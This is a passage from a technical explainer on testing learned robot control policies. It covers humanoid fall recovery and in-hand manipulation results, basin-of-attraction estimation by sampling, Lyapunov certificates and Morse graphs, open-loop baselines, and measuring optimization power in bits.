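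On hardware, the size of the push is often unknown. A person's hand gives way as the robot moves, so the same shove delivers different impulses to different policies. According to van Marum and colleagues, the vast majority of earlier work on two-legged robots relied on videos instead of repeatable measurements. A video can show that a recovery is possible, but not how many attempts came before it. ADP's hardware evidence is a video of pushes by hand, described in the paper as qualitative. *Booster Lab* (2026) used a 10 kg ball released from a height of 1.3 m, which arrives at about 5 m/s with a momentum of about 50 N·s. This indicates the size of the push, but doesn't give a success rate.

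### Getting up from the floor

A robot that has fallen may still be inside the basin if its policy can get it back up. Poddar and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials with the H1-2, from random starting poses and unscripted falls. It recovered in 93.4% of them, in five seconds on average. Most failures occurred when the robot got stuck with its limbs against the ground and could not rise before the episode ended. Such poses behave like a second target set with its own basin, at least until the end of the episode. In training, episodes ended if the centre of mass had not risen for two seconds, which happened in 6.7% of them. If the 10,000 trials used the same rule, some of the stuck robots might have freed themselves with more time.

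The policy did worse when Poddar and colleagues moved it to a second simulator, MuJoCo, and pushed the robot while it was recovering. They counted a recovery only if the centre of mass stayed above 0.85 m for at least a second, with almost no vertical motion. Without pushes, the robot recovered every time from all five starting poses. With a push of 200 newtons, it recovered more than half the time from standing or squatting. From sitting or lying on its back, the rate fell below 25% once the force exceeded 100 newtons, well within the range of forces used in training. The real H1-2 got up in all ten trials and stayed up unaided in seven. In the other three, its joints began to oscillate after it got up, and the operators intervened.

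Fu and colleagues trained a single network to walk and get up, with no input indicating which to do. When the robot was upright, it earned reward for following the velocity command and resembling examples of walking. Otherwise, it earned reward for raising its torso and resembling examples of getting up. Half the training episodes started from a frame of a getting-up movement, and sudden velocity changes of up to 5 m/s made walking robots fall. Early in training, an upward force of 400 newtons on the head, more than half the robot's weight, helped it rise. The force shrank once the robot succeeded more than 80% of the time. The robot needed no force after about 1,900 training iterations, while a version trained without the force took about 16,900 to reach 80% success.

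In simulation, the robot got up from 96.8% of random fallen poses. When knocked down while walking, it got up and resumed the commanded velocity in 97% of trials. These results come from one training run, so they don't show how much results would vary between runs.

Fu and colleagues also trained a policy to copy one recorded getting-up movement. Both this policy and the ReLoco policy succeeded in 100% of trials that started from poses in that recording. From random fallen poses, the copying policy succeeded in 49.7% of trials and ReLoco in 98.3%, so testing only from the recorded poses would have missed the difference.

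Fu and colleagues report the outcome of every kick to the real Tiangong robot. Of 47 kicks while it was standing, five didn't knock it over, 34 led to a fall and a recovery, and eight triggered a protective hardware shutdown. They report recovery in all 34 falls in which the policy stayed active. If the shutdowns count as failures, the robot ended upright in 39 of 47 cases, or 83%. Another 21 kicks hit the robot while it was walking or running. It kept its balance after 16, fell and then resumed its motion after four, and shut down after one. These hardware tests therefore include only four cases of the robot falling while moving, getting up and continuing, and the force of the kicks is unknown.

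### Heavier loads and real floors

A heavy load changes the rule f that governs the robot's motion, so the closed loop has a new basin that may be much smaller. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simulated G1, which weighs 35 kg unloaded. Its policy, FIRM, builds on five human demonstrations of falling and rising, and keeps choosing the stored key pose that best fits its recent observations. The paper compares FIRM with HoST, a method from *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (2025) that learns to stand up without demonstrations. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot stood up and stayed up.

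| Extra load | 10 kg | 12 kg | 15 kg | 20 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoST | 78.4% | 61.0% | 35.6% | 5.0% |
| FIRM | 75.6% | 72.6% | 60.2% | 21.2% |

Xu and colleagues write that FIRM degrades only slightly under load. That is fair up to 12 kg, but at 20 kg FIRM fails almost four times out of five. The two methods perform about equally with 10 kg, so a test at that load alone would have suggested that they had similar basins. FIRM's training apparently varied the payload by no more than 1 kg, so the loads in the table are far outside the training range.

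In the same study, HoST's high success rate in simulation did not carry over to hardware. It succeeded in 99.4% of simulated trials on flat ground, but in only one of ten trials with a real G1 on a flat mat, because the robot's legs often crossed as it rose and it soon lost its balance. FIRM succeeded in 96.3% of the simulated trials and all ten real ones. Fu and colleagues, working with a different robot, also found a 99.9% success rate for HoST in simulation.

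That result may be due more to the transfer than to the method. Xu and colleagues retrained HoST from its published code, and the original HoST paper reports that a real G1 stood up stably indoors and outdoors. The mat was also an easy test for other controllers. The manufacturer's routine, a fixed sequence of joint movements, succeeded in all ten trials, as did FIRM. On slippery plastic sheets, FIRM succeeded in eight of ten trials and the fixed routine in seven, which is not a meaningful difference with so few trials.

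### Objects in robot hands

In-hand reorientation means turning an object with the fingers to a chosen orientation. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI trained a policy to do this with a block on the palm of a five-fingered Shadow Hand. The reward at each step was the reduction in the angle between the block's orientation and the goal, with a bonus of 5 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 20 for dropping the block. When the block reached a goal, the policy received another, until the block fell. Each new goal moves the target set, so the length of a run depends on how many targets the closed loop reaches before it leaves the basin.

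The policy was trained entirely in simulation. The simulator varied the size of the block by up to 5%, the masses by up to 50% and the friction by up to 30%, and applied small random forces to the block. The policy then worked on the physical hand. OpenAI later used a similar system to manipulate a Rubik's cube. In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) transferred the block task to a different hand, the Allegro Hand.

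A dropped object is usually outside the basin because the fingers can't touch it once it is on the floor, so no policy for that hand could bring it back. A fallen humanoid has a better chance of recovering, because its motors still move its body and it can push against the floor. If training episodes end when an object is dropped, the policy also gets no practice with dropped objects that are still within reach.

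Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses*, tested whether a robot hand could recover an object that had come loose but was still within reach. The hand had to bring the object to within 10 mm and 10 degrees of a target position and orientation and keep it there for one second. In 720 simulated trials, the object started on the upturned palm with no fingers gripping it. A policy trained from variations on a single grasp lifted the object and reached the first target in 33.8% of trials, compared with 72.9% for a policy trained from many different grasps. Both policies had the same number of starting states in training, and dropping the object ended a training episode for both, so the wider variety of grasps probably explains the larger basin. In a single demonstration on the real hand, an experimenter twice disturbed an object that had reached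 its target, and the fingers brought it back both times.

Other recent tests disturb the object while the hand is using it. In *HiFun* (2026), a hand whose arm stayed fixed retrieved an angle spreader from a toolbox in 18 of 20 trials with external forces. In one case, a collision turned the tool and broke the thumb's contact with it. The system went back to an earlier point in its reference movement, and the learned finger corrections then restored the grip. The recovery depended on both the rewinding and the learned corrections, so the trained network alone might not have recovered.

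Designers must also choose which kind of disturbance to train on. In *A Reconfigurable Dual-Opposition Architecture for Single-Hand Assembly and Manipulation* (2026), half of the fine-tuning episodes included one to four brief forces of at most 0.5 newtons. *In-Hand Manipulation of Articulated Tools with Dexterous Robot Hands with Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) instead changed the force a little at each step, as a random walk. Such a force can build up in one direction, much as gravity's pull on a tool shifts when the hand tilts. The policies trained this way held their tools more securely under disturbance.

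The rule for success matters as much for hands as for legs. *Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design* (2026) counts a trial as a success if a real robot hand holds an object for at least ten seconds and rotates it by at least 0.15 of a turn (54 degrees). The rotation requirement excludes a hand that only grips the object. But trials can last up to 35 seconds, so a trial in which the hand turns the object far enough and drops it after 11 seconds still counts as a success, even though the object has left the basin of attraction for good.

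## Estimating the basin of attraction

A recovery test shows whether a few chosen pushes or poses leave the policy inside its basin. To learn how far the basin extends, a tester has to consider the whole state space, the set of all possible configurations. The tester can run the policy from many random starts and count how often it converges, prove that every start in some region converges, or divide the state space into cells and work out which cells lead where. Sampling works for any policy the tester can run, but the other two methods reveal much more about the basin when the system has only a few variables.

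### Sampling

The tester chooses a target set, a horizon and a distribution of starting states, runs the policy n times and counts the runs that converge. If a share p converge, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the interval within 1.96 standard errors of p contains the true share in about 95% of such experiments. The H1-2 humanoid recovered in 93.4% of 10,000 simulated trials. The standard error is √(0.934 × 0.066/10,000), or 0.25 percentage points, so the margin is about ±0.5 points. Halving the margin would take four times as many runs. The formula doesn't depend on the number of variables, so 10,000 runs give the same precision for a humanoid as for a pendulum at the same p.

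If every run converges, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is too optimistic. The 3/n rule, used earlier for the steps of a long run, also works for independent starts, so 10,000 runs without a failure are good evidence that fewer than 3 starts in 10,000 (0.03%) fail.

These figures hold only for the distribution of starts used in the test. The faulty corridor policy, for example, steps left from cell 4 and therefore reaches cell 10 only from cells 5 to 10. Its basin is the same in every test, but its success rate is 60% if the tester draws starts from the whole corridor, 100% from the right half and 20% from the left half.

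The range of starts matters even more when the system has more variables. A circle that touches all four sides of a square fills 79% of it, but a 12-dimensional ball that touches every face of its box fills only 0.03%. A policy can therefore have a low success rate over a wide range of starts even if its basin is wide in every direction. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* with a pole balanced on a cart, which has only four variables. The basin they eventually found filled less than 1% of the box from which they drew training points.

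A success rate also gives little information about the basin's shape. The humanoid's 6.6% failure rate could come from one family of awkward poses or from small regions scattered across the state space. Plotting successes and failures against two or three variables helps, but rare failures may not appear in the plot. If one start in 10,000 fails, 10,000 random runs have a 37% chance of including no failures. An adversarial search, which looks for failures deliberately, is better suited to finding worst cases.

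### Lyapunov functions

To prove that a whole region lies in the basin, engineers use a function V that works like height in a valley. It is named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. For a target configuration s*, V must satisfy

- V(s*) = 0, and V(s) > 0 for every other s in the region;
- V(f(s, π(s))) < V(s) for every s in the region except s*.

The second condition means that each step of the closed loop goes downhill. (For a system in continuous time, the rate of change of V must be negative.)

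For any number c, the configurations with V(s) ≤ c form a sublevel set. Suppose that V falls from all of them except s*, and that no step leaves the region where V is defined. A run that starts in the set then stays in it, because leaving would require V to rise above c. If the set is also closed and bounded, and V and the closed loop are continuous, V tends to zero along the run. Otherwise V would level off at some v > 0, and the run would stay among configurations with V between v and c. The drop per step has a smallest value ε > 0 there, so V would fall below v after more than (c − v)/ε steps, which is a contradiction. The run therefore converges on s*, and every start in the sublevel set is in the basin.

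In the corridor, V can be the distance to cell 10, which is 10 minus the cell number. The faulty policy's step from cell 4 to cell 3 raises V from 6 to 7, but V falls at every step from cells 5 to 9. The largest usable c is therefore 5, which certifies cells 5 to 10, and these are exactly the cells in the basin.

A worse choice of V gives a smaller certified region. The original always-right policy has a basin of all ten cells. If we swap the values of V at cells 7 and 8, the step from 7 to 8 raises V from 2 to 3, so the certified set shrinks to cells 9 and 10. A small certified region may therefore result from the choice of V rather than from the policy.

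### Training and checking V

Nobody can guess a good V for a system that contains a neural network, so researchers usually train a second network to represent it. Training adjusts V at a finite number of points, but the conditions have to hold everywhere between them as well. Learner-verifier training deals with this in a loop:

1. The learner adjusts V until the conditions hold at all the training points.
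2. The verifier searches the whole region for a point where V fails to fall.
3. If it finds one, the point joins the training set and the learner tries again. If it proves that there are none, V is a certificate.

One common verifier is dReal, a program that checks whether any point in a region satisfies a set of formulas. Another is α,β-CROWN, which calculates bounds on a network's output over a box of inputs and splits the box until the bounds are tight enough.

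Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, use a simpler procedure. They train V once on a grid of 50 by 50 points, then have dReal check the small square around each point in the region. If dReal finds a violation, they discard that point and every point with a higher V, so the remaining region is still a sublevel set. They treat the area next to the target separately because V changes so little there that rounding errors could give the wrong sign. Both examples have two variables and known equations, and neither contains a trained policy.

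Li and colleagues wanted to certify much larger regions. They used Vladimir Zubov's theorem that a suitable function W is below 1 inside the basin and nowhere else. One such function is the distance from the target, raised to a power, summed over the whole run and mapped into the range from 0 to 1. A run that never arrives has an infinite total, so W = 1. During training, the current estimate of W showed roughly where the edge of the basin was, so they could draw one batch of training points from inside the basin and another from near or beyond the edge. They also enlarged the training box whenever converging runs travelled outside it. A second stage removed counterexamples.

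The table compares the volume of the resulting regions with the best earlier result for each system.

| System | Variables | Gain in volume | Strongest check passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four simple systems, two of them at two control limits | 2 | 2.3 to 6 times | Formal proof |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 330 times | Formal proof |
| Planar aircraft and planar quadrotor | 6 | 380 and 150,000 times | Search found no counterexample |
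| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | No earlier result | Over a million sampled runs converged |

The paper reports gains of 5 to 150,000 times, although some of the two-variable gains are smaller. In six dimensions, volume grows with the sixth power of width, so a region 150,000 times larger is only about 7.3 times as wide in each direction.

Verification was also much faster after Li and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN to continuous-time systems. It took three to four seconds for each two-variable case, while dReal took between two minutes and eleven hours. But α,β-CROWN needed 21 hours for the pole on a cart, and dReal returned no answer. For the planar quadrotor, 58 hours of computation proved only that runs starting in a smaller region never leave it. With 12 variables, longer searches still found points where V did not decrease, so the evidence there comes from sampling. By the 3/n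 rule, a million successful runs suggest that fewer than three starts in a million fail, if the sampled starts covered the region evenly.

The policy may still succeed from a state that is a counterexample to V. When Li and colleagues left out the second stage for the cart and the planar quadrotor, every sampled run still converged, but the search found counterexamples every time. The problem may well have been in V rather than in the closed loop.

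A more serious limitation is that Li and colleagues trained the controller and V together, so the larger volumes may come partly from better controllers and not just from tighter estimates. A tester who can't change a finished policy has to find a V that fits it, and there may be no simple one. The tester also needs the equations of motion, which are rarely available in full for a robot hand or a warehouse.

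### Disturbances and noise

The proof above assumes that nothing interferes after the start. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2026) allows a disturbance that can change at every step, within known limits. V then has to fall even for the worst possible disturbance. This covers repeated pushes like those that kept the corridor policy away from cell 10. If a push can cancel any move to the right, V = 10 − cell is not guaranteed to fall, so it can't be used to prove that the policy reaches cell 10.

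The examples have two or three variables and include a simplified power system and a rod with an uncertain pivot point. Certificates trained without the disturbance covered more of the state space than those trained with it when the verifier ignored the disturbance, but they failed in two of three examples when the verifier included it.

Random noise calls for a probabilistic guarantee, because an unlucky sequence can push a run out of almost any region. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Su, De Sterck and Liu, 2025) requires V to fall on average. A run from s₀ then stays in the sublevel set V < c and converges with probability at least 1 − V(s₀)/c. If V reaches c with probability q, its average is at least qc. That average can't exceed V(s₀), so q is at most V(s₀)/c. For example, a run that starts with V at a tenth of c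 converges with probability at least 90%.

The bound applies when the noise vanishes at the target, and Su and colleagues tested it on an oscillator with two variables. From one starting point outside the basin that exists without noise, more than 10% of 10,000 simulated runs converged. Noise can therefore enlarge the set of starting points with some chance of converging, but a tester who requires a 99% chance would still exclude this one.

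### Morse graphs

A Lyapunov function needs a target from the outset, and so does a success rate. Vieira, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *Morse Graphs*, describe a method that finds the targets as well as their basins. It needs only a simulator that can start anywhere:

1. Divide the state space into a grid of cells.
2. From each corner of every cell, run the closed loop for a short time and record where it lands.
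3. Draw arrows from each cell to all the cells that some start inside it might reach. This takes a number L, the most by which the distance between two starts can multiply during the short run. Every point in a cell of diameter d is within d/2 of a corner, so it lands within Ld/2 of where that corner landed. The arrows go to every cell that touches a ball of this radius around any of the landing points.
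4. Find the strongly connected components, which are groups of cells in which arrows lead from each cell to all the others. A group with at least one arrow inside it is somewhere the system might stay or keep returning to.
5. Draw a smaller graph, the Morse graph, with one node for each of these groups and arrows to show which groups lead to which. The nodes with no way out mark the attractors.
6. Assign a cell to an attractor's basin if its arrows lead to that attractor and no other recurrent group. The remaining cells are undecided.

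For the faulty corridor policy, the arrows run from cell 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 back to 3. Another chain runs from cell 5 to cell 10, which has an arrow to itself. The method finds two attractors, {3, 4} with cells 1 to 4 as its basin, and {10} with cells 5 to 10 as its basin. A sampling test that checked only whether the policy reached cell 10 would have shown a 40% failure rate.

Of the three approaches, only the Morse graph has a built-in way to find target sets that nobody specified in advance. A tester who uses sampling can also find some of them, but has to record where the failed runs ended and look for clusters among those endpoints.

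The grid can also create false attractors. If each grid cell covers two corridor cells, the always-right policy's step from 1 to 2 stays inside the first pair. That pair has an arrow to itself and looks like a place where the policy might stay, as do the other four pairs. Runs of two steps solve the problem because they carry the policy from each of the first four pairs into the next, so only the pair with cell 10 keeps its arrow to itself.

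Vieira and colleagues analysed a learned policy for a simulated car that can't reverse. On a coarse grid, the attractor looked like a loop, although in a separate test the policy reached the target position and heading from all one million starts. When the car arrived with the wrong heading, it drove in a circle to correct it, and the grid was too coarse to distinguish this detour from endless circling. A finer grid gave a smaller attractor that contained the target. A tester who finds a loop should therefore refine the grid before concluding that the policy circles forever.

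The method identified 98.5% of the true basin for a learned policy that swings up a pendulum, using 65,536 cells. A Lyapunov neural network, which starts from a known safe region and tries to expand it, identified 30.18% and used about 50 times as many simulation steps. The "true" basin is itself an estimate from 3.1 million starts, each with five seconds to reach the target. But when a conventional controller ran the pendulum, both methods identified about 97.5%.

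For the same car under a conventional controller, the Morse graph method could not assign any of the basin, and a single attractor filled 74% of the state space. The rival methods did estimate a basin, but they wrongly included some starts from which the car misses the target. The Morse graph did at least make it clear that the grid was too coarse.

The guarantee depends on L, which testers usually have to estimate. If the estimate is too low, the graph may lack arrows for transitions the system can make. When a robot's foot might catch on a step, two almost identical starts can end far apart, so there may be no finite L.

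The number of cells in the grid grows even faster as variables are added. With 100 divisions per variable, two variables need 10,000 cells, four need 100 million and 67 need 10¹³⁴. The largest system that Vieira and colleagues analysed this way has four variables.

### Compressing the state space

A controlled robot uses only part of its state space. A walking humanoid's joints move together, so a few numbers may describe most of what matters. *MORALS* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan et al., 2023) uses this to analyse much larger systems. It trains one network to compress each state into a point in a latent space, usually a square, another to reconstruct the state from that point, and a third to predict how the point moves. It then builds the Morse graph on a grid over the latent space, using recorded runs instead of new runs from every cell.

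For a simulated humanoid with 67 state variables and a learned policy for getting up, MORALS found a desired attractor, in which the robot stands, and an undesired one. Of the starts it placed in the desired basin, 91% succeeded (precision), and it placed 91% of all successful starts there (recall). On recordings of a real three-fingered hand pushing a cube, with 96 variables, precision was 90% and recall was 97%.

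These figures are less impressive than they look, because both policies succeeded from 80–90% of starts. When the latent space for the humanoid had three dimensions instead of two, MORALS assigned all of it to the desired basin, and its precision was still 89%. The two-dimensional map was thus only about two percentage points more precise than a rule that always predicts success. A harder version of the task, which limited the humanoid's speed, gives better evidence. MORALS had 78% precision and 96% recall on that version, although the policy succeeded from only about 50–65% of starts.

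The finding of exactly two attractors also needs to be read with care, because Vieira and colleagues restarted every trial in which MORALS found fewer than two. The humanoid's original graph had 12 nodes, which they merged into success, failure and undecided using the known outcomes of the recorded runs. Merging is convenient for predicting success, but the seven nodes labeled "failure" might include several different ways of ending up on the floor, so someone who wants to know where the policy goes should look at them before merging.

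Compression weakens the guarantee because the Morse graph now describes the network's predictions, not the robot. Two states with different outcomes may share a latent point, and small prediction errors can carry a run across the edge of the basin. Vieira and colleagues therefore don't claim that their estimated basin is conservative. Increasing L widens the safety margin around each prediction, but quadrupling it raised precision for the humanoid only from 91% to 92%, while recall fell to 48%. MORALS may also find only one attractor if too few of the recorded runs start near the edge of the basin.

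*V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the state variables with images. It reduces each frame to a black-and-white silhouette, then compresses short sequences of frames, because a single image doesn't show speed. Its accuracy is reported as an F-score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. For the humanoid, the F-score was 0.54 with a two-dimensional latent space and 0.84 with a three-dimensional one, compared with 0.91 and 0.94 for MORALS. With three dimensions, every start that V-MORALS placed in the desired basin succeeded, but it missed 27% of the successful starts. Random noise in the images reduced the F-score to 0.30 or less.

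Too much compression can also add false attractors to the graph. V-MORALS found several attractors for the pendulum in a two-dimensional latent space, but only the expected two in three dimensions. Aladin and colleagues chose how many steps to predict partly so that the graph would have few attractors. The number of attractors in such a graph is therefore weak evidence of how many target sets the policy has.

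### Choosing a method

The table sets out what each method requires and the largest systems mentioned above.

| Method | Needs | Result | Largest system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A simulator or robot, a named target | Share of starts that converge, with a margin of error | No fixed limit |
| Lyapunov function | Equations of motion, a named target | Proof for every start in a region | 4 variables with full proof |
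| Morse graph | Short runs from every cell, a bound L | Attractors and basins, as finely as the grid allows | 4 variables |
| MORALS | Recorded runs with known outcomes | Approximate attractors and basins | 96 variables |

In a small maze or another finite environment without randomness, the tester can run the policy from every starting state. For a continuous system with up to about four variables, a Morse graph is a good first step because it shows where the policy goes without requiring the tester to choose a target first. The policy's memory counts towards the number of variables, so a pendulum can have too many for a grid if its policy has a large memory. If failure would be serious and the equations are known, it is then worth trying to certify a region around the target that matters.

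For a humanoid or a robot hand, most of the evidence has to come from sampling. The tester should save the final configuration of every run, including the failures. If several runs end in similar configurations, this suggests a target set, and the tester can check whether the policy stays there by restarting it from those configurations with a longer horizon. The same recordings can be used to train a latent map like the one in MORALS. The cells that the map leaves undecided are good places to sample more starting states, and any new attractor on the map needs the same restart test in the full simulator.

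## Separating the policy's contribution from the environment's

A basin of attraction is a property of the closed loop of policy and environment, so even mapping it perfectly doesn't show how much the policy contributes. *The ground of optimization* illustrates this with a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley, first alone and then with a robot whose goal is to get it there. In a smooth valley the ball ends up in the same place either way, so a tester who saw only its final position couldn't tell whether the robot had done anything. If somebody puts a barrier across the slope, the ball alone stops behind it, but a capable robot lifts the ball over.

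Walking robots present the same difficulty, since some legged machines can walk without any controller.

### Machines that walk by themselves

*Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes a machine with stiff legs, curved feet and a hinge at the hip. Its outer legs moved as one on either side of a central leg, so it couldn't fall sideways. Tiny motors lifted the feet clear of the ground, but nothing measured or corrected the gait. McGeer started the machine by hand at the top of a ramp, and within a few steps it settled into a steady walk. It walked at 0.46 m/s on a 2.5% slope.

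This gait is a limit cycle. McGeer calculated that each step multiplies the three components of a small error by about 0.70, −0.05 and −0.83. A minus sign means that the component changes direction at every step. All three numbers are smaller than 1 in size, so small errors die away. The component that shrinks most slowly falls to about 16% of its original size in ten steps (0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.16).

The basin is small, however. The machine falls over if somebody stands it upright and lets go, and many passive walkers tolerate an error of only a few percent in the starting speed of one leg. McGeer calculated that a typical walker survives a horizontal push about a quarter as strong as the one needed to topple a similar machine standing with its legs locked apart. Some harder pushes do less harm than weaker ones, as in the tests on the humanoid Digit. An irregular edge to the basin can therefore come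 from the mechanics of walking rather than a fault in the policy.

Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001), in *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees*, removed the support against falling sideways. Their machine was 85 cm tall, and its arms swung with its legs to steady it. On a slope of 3.1 degrees, it walked steadily in about 80% of launches by a practised person, but reached the end of a 5 m ramp without walking off the side in only about 15%. If a trained policy controlled this machine, staying on the ramp would be much better evidence of the policy's contribution than a steady gait, which the machine usually achieves without a policy.

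Level ground is a harder test because passive walkers need the slope for energy. Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005), in *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers*, used small power sources in place of gravity in three robots, which then walked on level ground. *Actuating a Simple 3D Passive Dynamic Walker* reports that simple controllers for such a robot were fairly easy to create and let it walk on the flat and even up a small slope. Tedrake, Zhang and Seung (2004), in *Stochastic policy gradient reinforcement learning on a simple 3D biped*, trained a policy from scratch on a physical robot modelled on a passive walker. The robot began to walk within a minute, and learning converged in about 20 minutes. Tedrake and colleagues attribute this speed to the robot's mechanics and to a large reduction in how much the policy had to learn.

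### Five comparisons

To find out what a policy adds, a tester can put simpler substitutes in its place while keeping the same starts, horizon and target set:

1. No action shows where the environment goes unaided. The tester has to define it, because zero torque lets a robot's joints go limp, while a constant position command makes them hold a pose.
2. Random actions show whether movement of any kind helps. Shaking may free a stuck object, for instance.
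3. A simple hand-written controller shows how far an obvious rule gets. If the trained policy does no better, training has added nothing to that rule.
4. A replay repeats the actions that the policy took in one run, but from a different start and without looking at the result.
5. The trained policy runs normally. Its advantage over the replay comes from reacting to what it observes.

In the ten-cell corridor, an agent that always stays put is in cell 10 after 20 steps only if it started there, which happens in 10% of runs. A policy that picks left, right or stay with equal probability also scores 10%, because it leaves the agent equally likely to be in any cell. The trained policy, the rule "always go right" and a replay all score 100%, the replay because every recorded action is "right". The policy therefore accounts for nearly all of the success without using any feedback. If the floor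 were a conveyor belt that moved the agent one cell to the right per step, staying put would also score 100%.

To test whether a policy relies on feedback, its recorded actions must be replayed from a new start or with a new disturbance. In a deterministic environment, replaying them from the same start reproduces the run exactly, whether or not the policy was reacting to anything. *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake* (2025) applies this test to a policy that reduces drag by controlling the flow behind a blunt object. Without control, the flow tends to occupy two states, which the policy merged into a single attractor. Replaying the same actions from a different random start left both states in place and markedly reduced the policy's benefits, so the policy must have depended on feedback.

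A failed replay doesn't prove that the task needs feedback. A recorded gait may fail only because it starts with the wrong foot. A fairer test is to search for the best fixed sequence of actions, as *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does. The paper shows that such a sequence can solve a task perfectly if nothing disturbs the system.

Chance events can make feedback valuable even then. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024), an agent moves twice. If it first goes down, it earns 20 whatever it does next. If it first goes up, it lands in one of two states with equal probability. One state gives a reward of 30 for going up next and nothing for going down, and the other does the reverse. A fixed sequence that begins with "up" earns 15 on average, so the best fixed sequence earns 20. An agent that sees which state it is in before its second move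 can go up first and earn 30 every time, so feedback adds 10.

Responding to new observations can also make a policy perform worse. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) studies policies trained to imitate demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. On some tasks, policies that chose about two dozen actions at a time did reasonably well, while policies that took a new observation before every action almost completely failed. A trained policy therefore may not outperform a replay of its own actions.

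### Locomotion without feedback

The best-known walking and running benchmarks turn out to need surprisingly little feedback. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, replaced the neural network with one oscillator per joint. The desired position of a joint at time t is

q(t) = a sin(θ(t) + φ) + b,

where a sets the size of the movement, b its centre and φ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θ advances at one rate during half of the cycle and at another rate during the other half. A search program adjusted these numbers to increase the return. Because the formula contains no observations, a computer could work out all the desired positions before the robot moved.

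The table compares the average returns with those of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for training neural-network policies. Each SAC policy was trained for a million steps.

| Simulated robot | Oscillators | Oscillators, three times the training | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 1,235 | 2,130 | 4,514 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 4,003 | 10,538 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 1,241 | 2,056 | 4,039 |
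| Swimmer | 356 | 357 | 240 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 1,508 | 2,500 | 3,192 |

The oscillators beat SAC on Swimmer and earned between 23% and 47% of its return on the other tasks with the same amount of training. They had about a dozen adjustable numbers, roughly 27,000 times fewer than SAC. These results show that a policy can earn a respectable return on these benchmarks without being able to correct its mistakes, but not that feedback is useless, since SAC was well ahead on four of the five tasks.

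A no-action baseline would also have been useful. Ant earns a bonus of 1 for every step in which its body stays within a certain range of heights, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so an Ant that stood still could collect close to 1,000. The oscillators' score of 1,235 is much less impressive by comparison. Two other trained methods, PPO and DDPG, averaged 796 and 265 on Ant, so standing still might have scored higher than both.

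The phrase "without feedback" applies only to the oscillators. A separate controller measured the position and speed of each joint to turn the oscillators' desired positions into torques, so the closed loop as a whole still contained feedback. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment because real robots usually have one, which is reasonable and fits Sutton and Barto's definition of the environment. The SAC policies, however, had to set the torques themselves.

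Sensor noise quickly reduced SAC's returns but had no effect on the oscillators, which don't use sensors. Raffin and colleagues also applied a 5-newton push in a random direction on about one step in 20, which did reduce the oscillators' returns. They acknowledge that this kind of controller can't recover from a fall.

Handling objects seems to depend more on feedback. *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Behavior Primitives for Diverse Manipulation Tasks* (2021) trains one network to choose among ready-made behaviours and another to set their parameters. In one version, the network that chose the behaviour received only the number of the current time step. This didn't help on the more complex tasks, although earlier work had suggested it would make learning easier.

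### Optimization power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a way to put a number on such comparisons in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank the possible outcomes from best to worst, and let p be the probability that a baseline does at least as well as the policy did. The policy's optimization power is then

−log₂ p bits.

A success counts for −log₂ p bits, where p is the baseline's success rate. That is 0 bits if the baseline always succeeds and about 5.6 bits if it succeeds in 2% of runs. Each halving of p adds one bit.

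In the simplest version, the baseline picks an outcome at random from all the possible ones. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) instead uses a default distribution, such as what would happen if nobody acted. Suppose the corridor again has the ten lamps that switch themselves off, and the target is "in cell 10 with every lamp off". Only one of the 10,240 configurations matches, so the random baseline credits the policy with 13.3 bits. If nobody acts, the lamps still switch off and the agent is in cell 10 in a tenth of runs, so the default distribution gives only 3.3 bits. The random baseline's extra ten bits come from the lamps, which the policy never touched. A tester should therefore estimate p by running a baseline in the environment, not by counting configurations.

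A policy's measured contribution also depends on the target, the terrain and the baseline. On a ramp, the walking machine of Collins and colleagues reaches a steady gait in 80% of launches without a policy, so a policy that kept it walking every time would contribute 0.3 bits toward that target. If the target is the end of the ramp, the unaided machine succeeds in 15% of launches and the policy would contribute 2.7 bits. On level ground the unaided machine never succeeds, so the formula gives infinity. But if the baseline were a hand-written controller that succeeded on level ground half the time, the policy would contribute 1 bit.

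An infinite score means that the baseline hasn't succeeded yet. If it fails in all of n runs, the 3/n rule gives good evidence only that its success probability p is below 3/n. That supports a power of at least 5.1 bits after 100 runs and 11.7 bits after 10,000. A tester can therefore raise this lower bound by running a hopeless baseline for longer.

The measure can also give a positive score to a policy that does worse than the baseline. For a policy that sometimes fails, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* averages the power over the outcomes. If the only outcomes are success and failure, a failure is worth 0 bits, because any baseline does at least as well as failing. If the baseline succeeds half the time, a success is worth 1 bit, so a policy that succeeds in 10% of runs scores 0.1 bits, while the baseline itself would score 0.5. Because the score is never negative, testers should report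 the success rates of both the policy and the baseline beside it.

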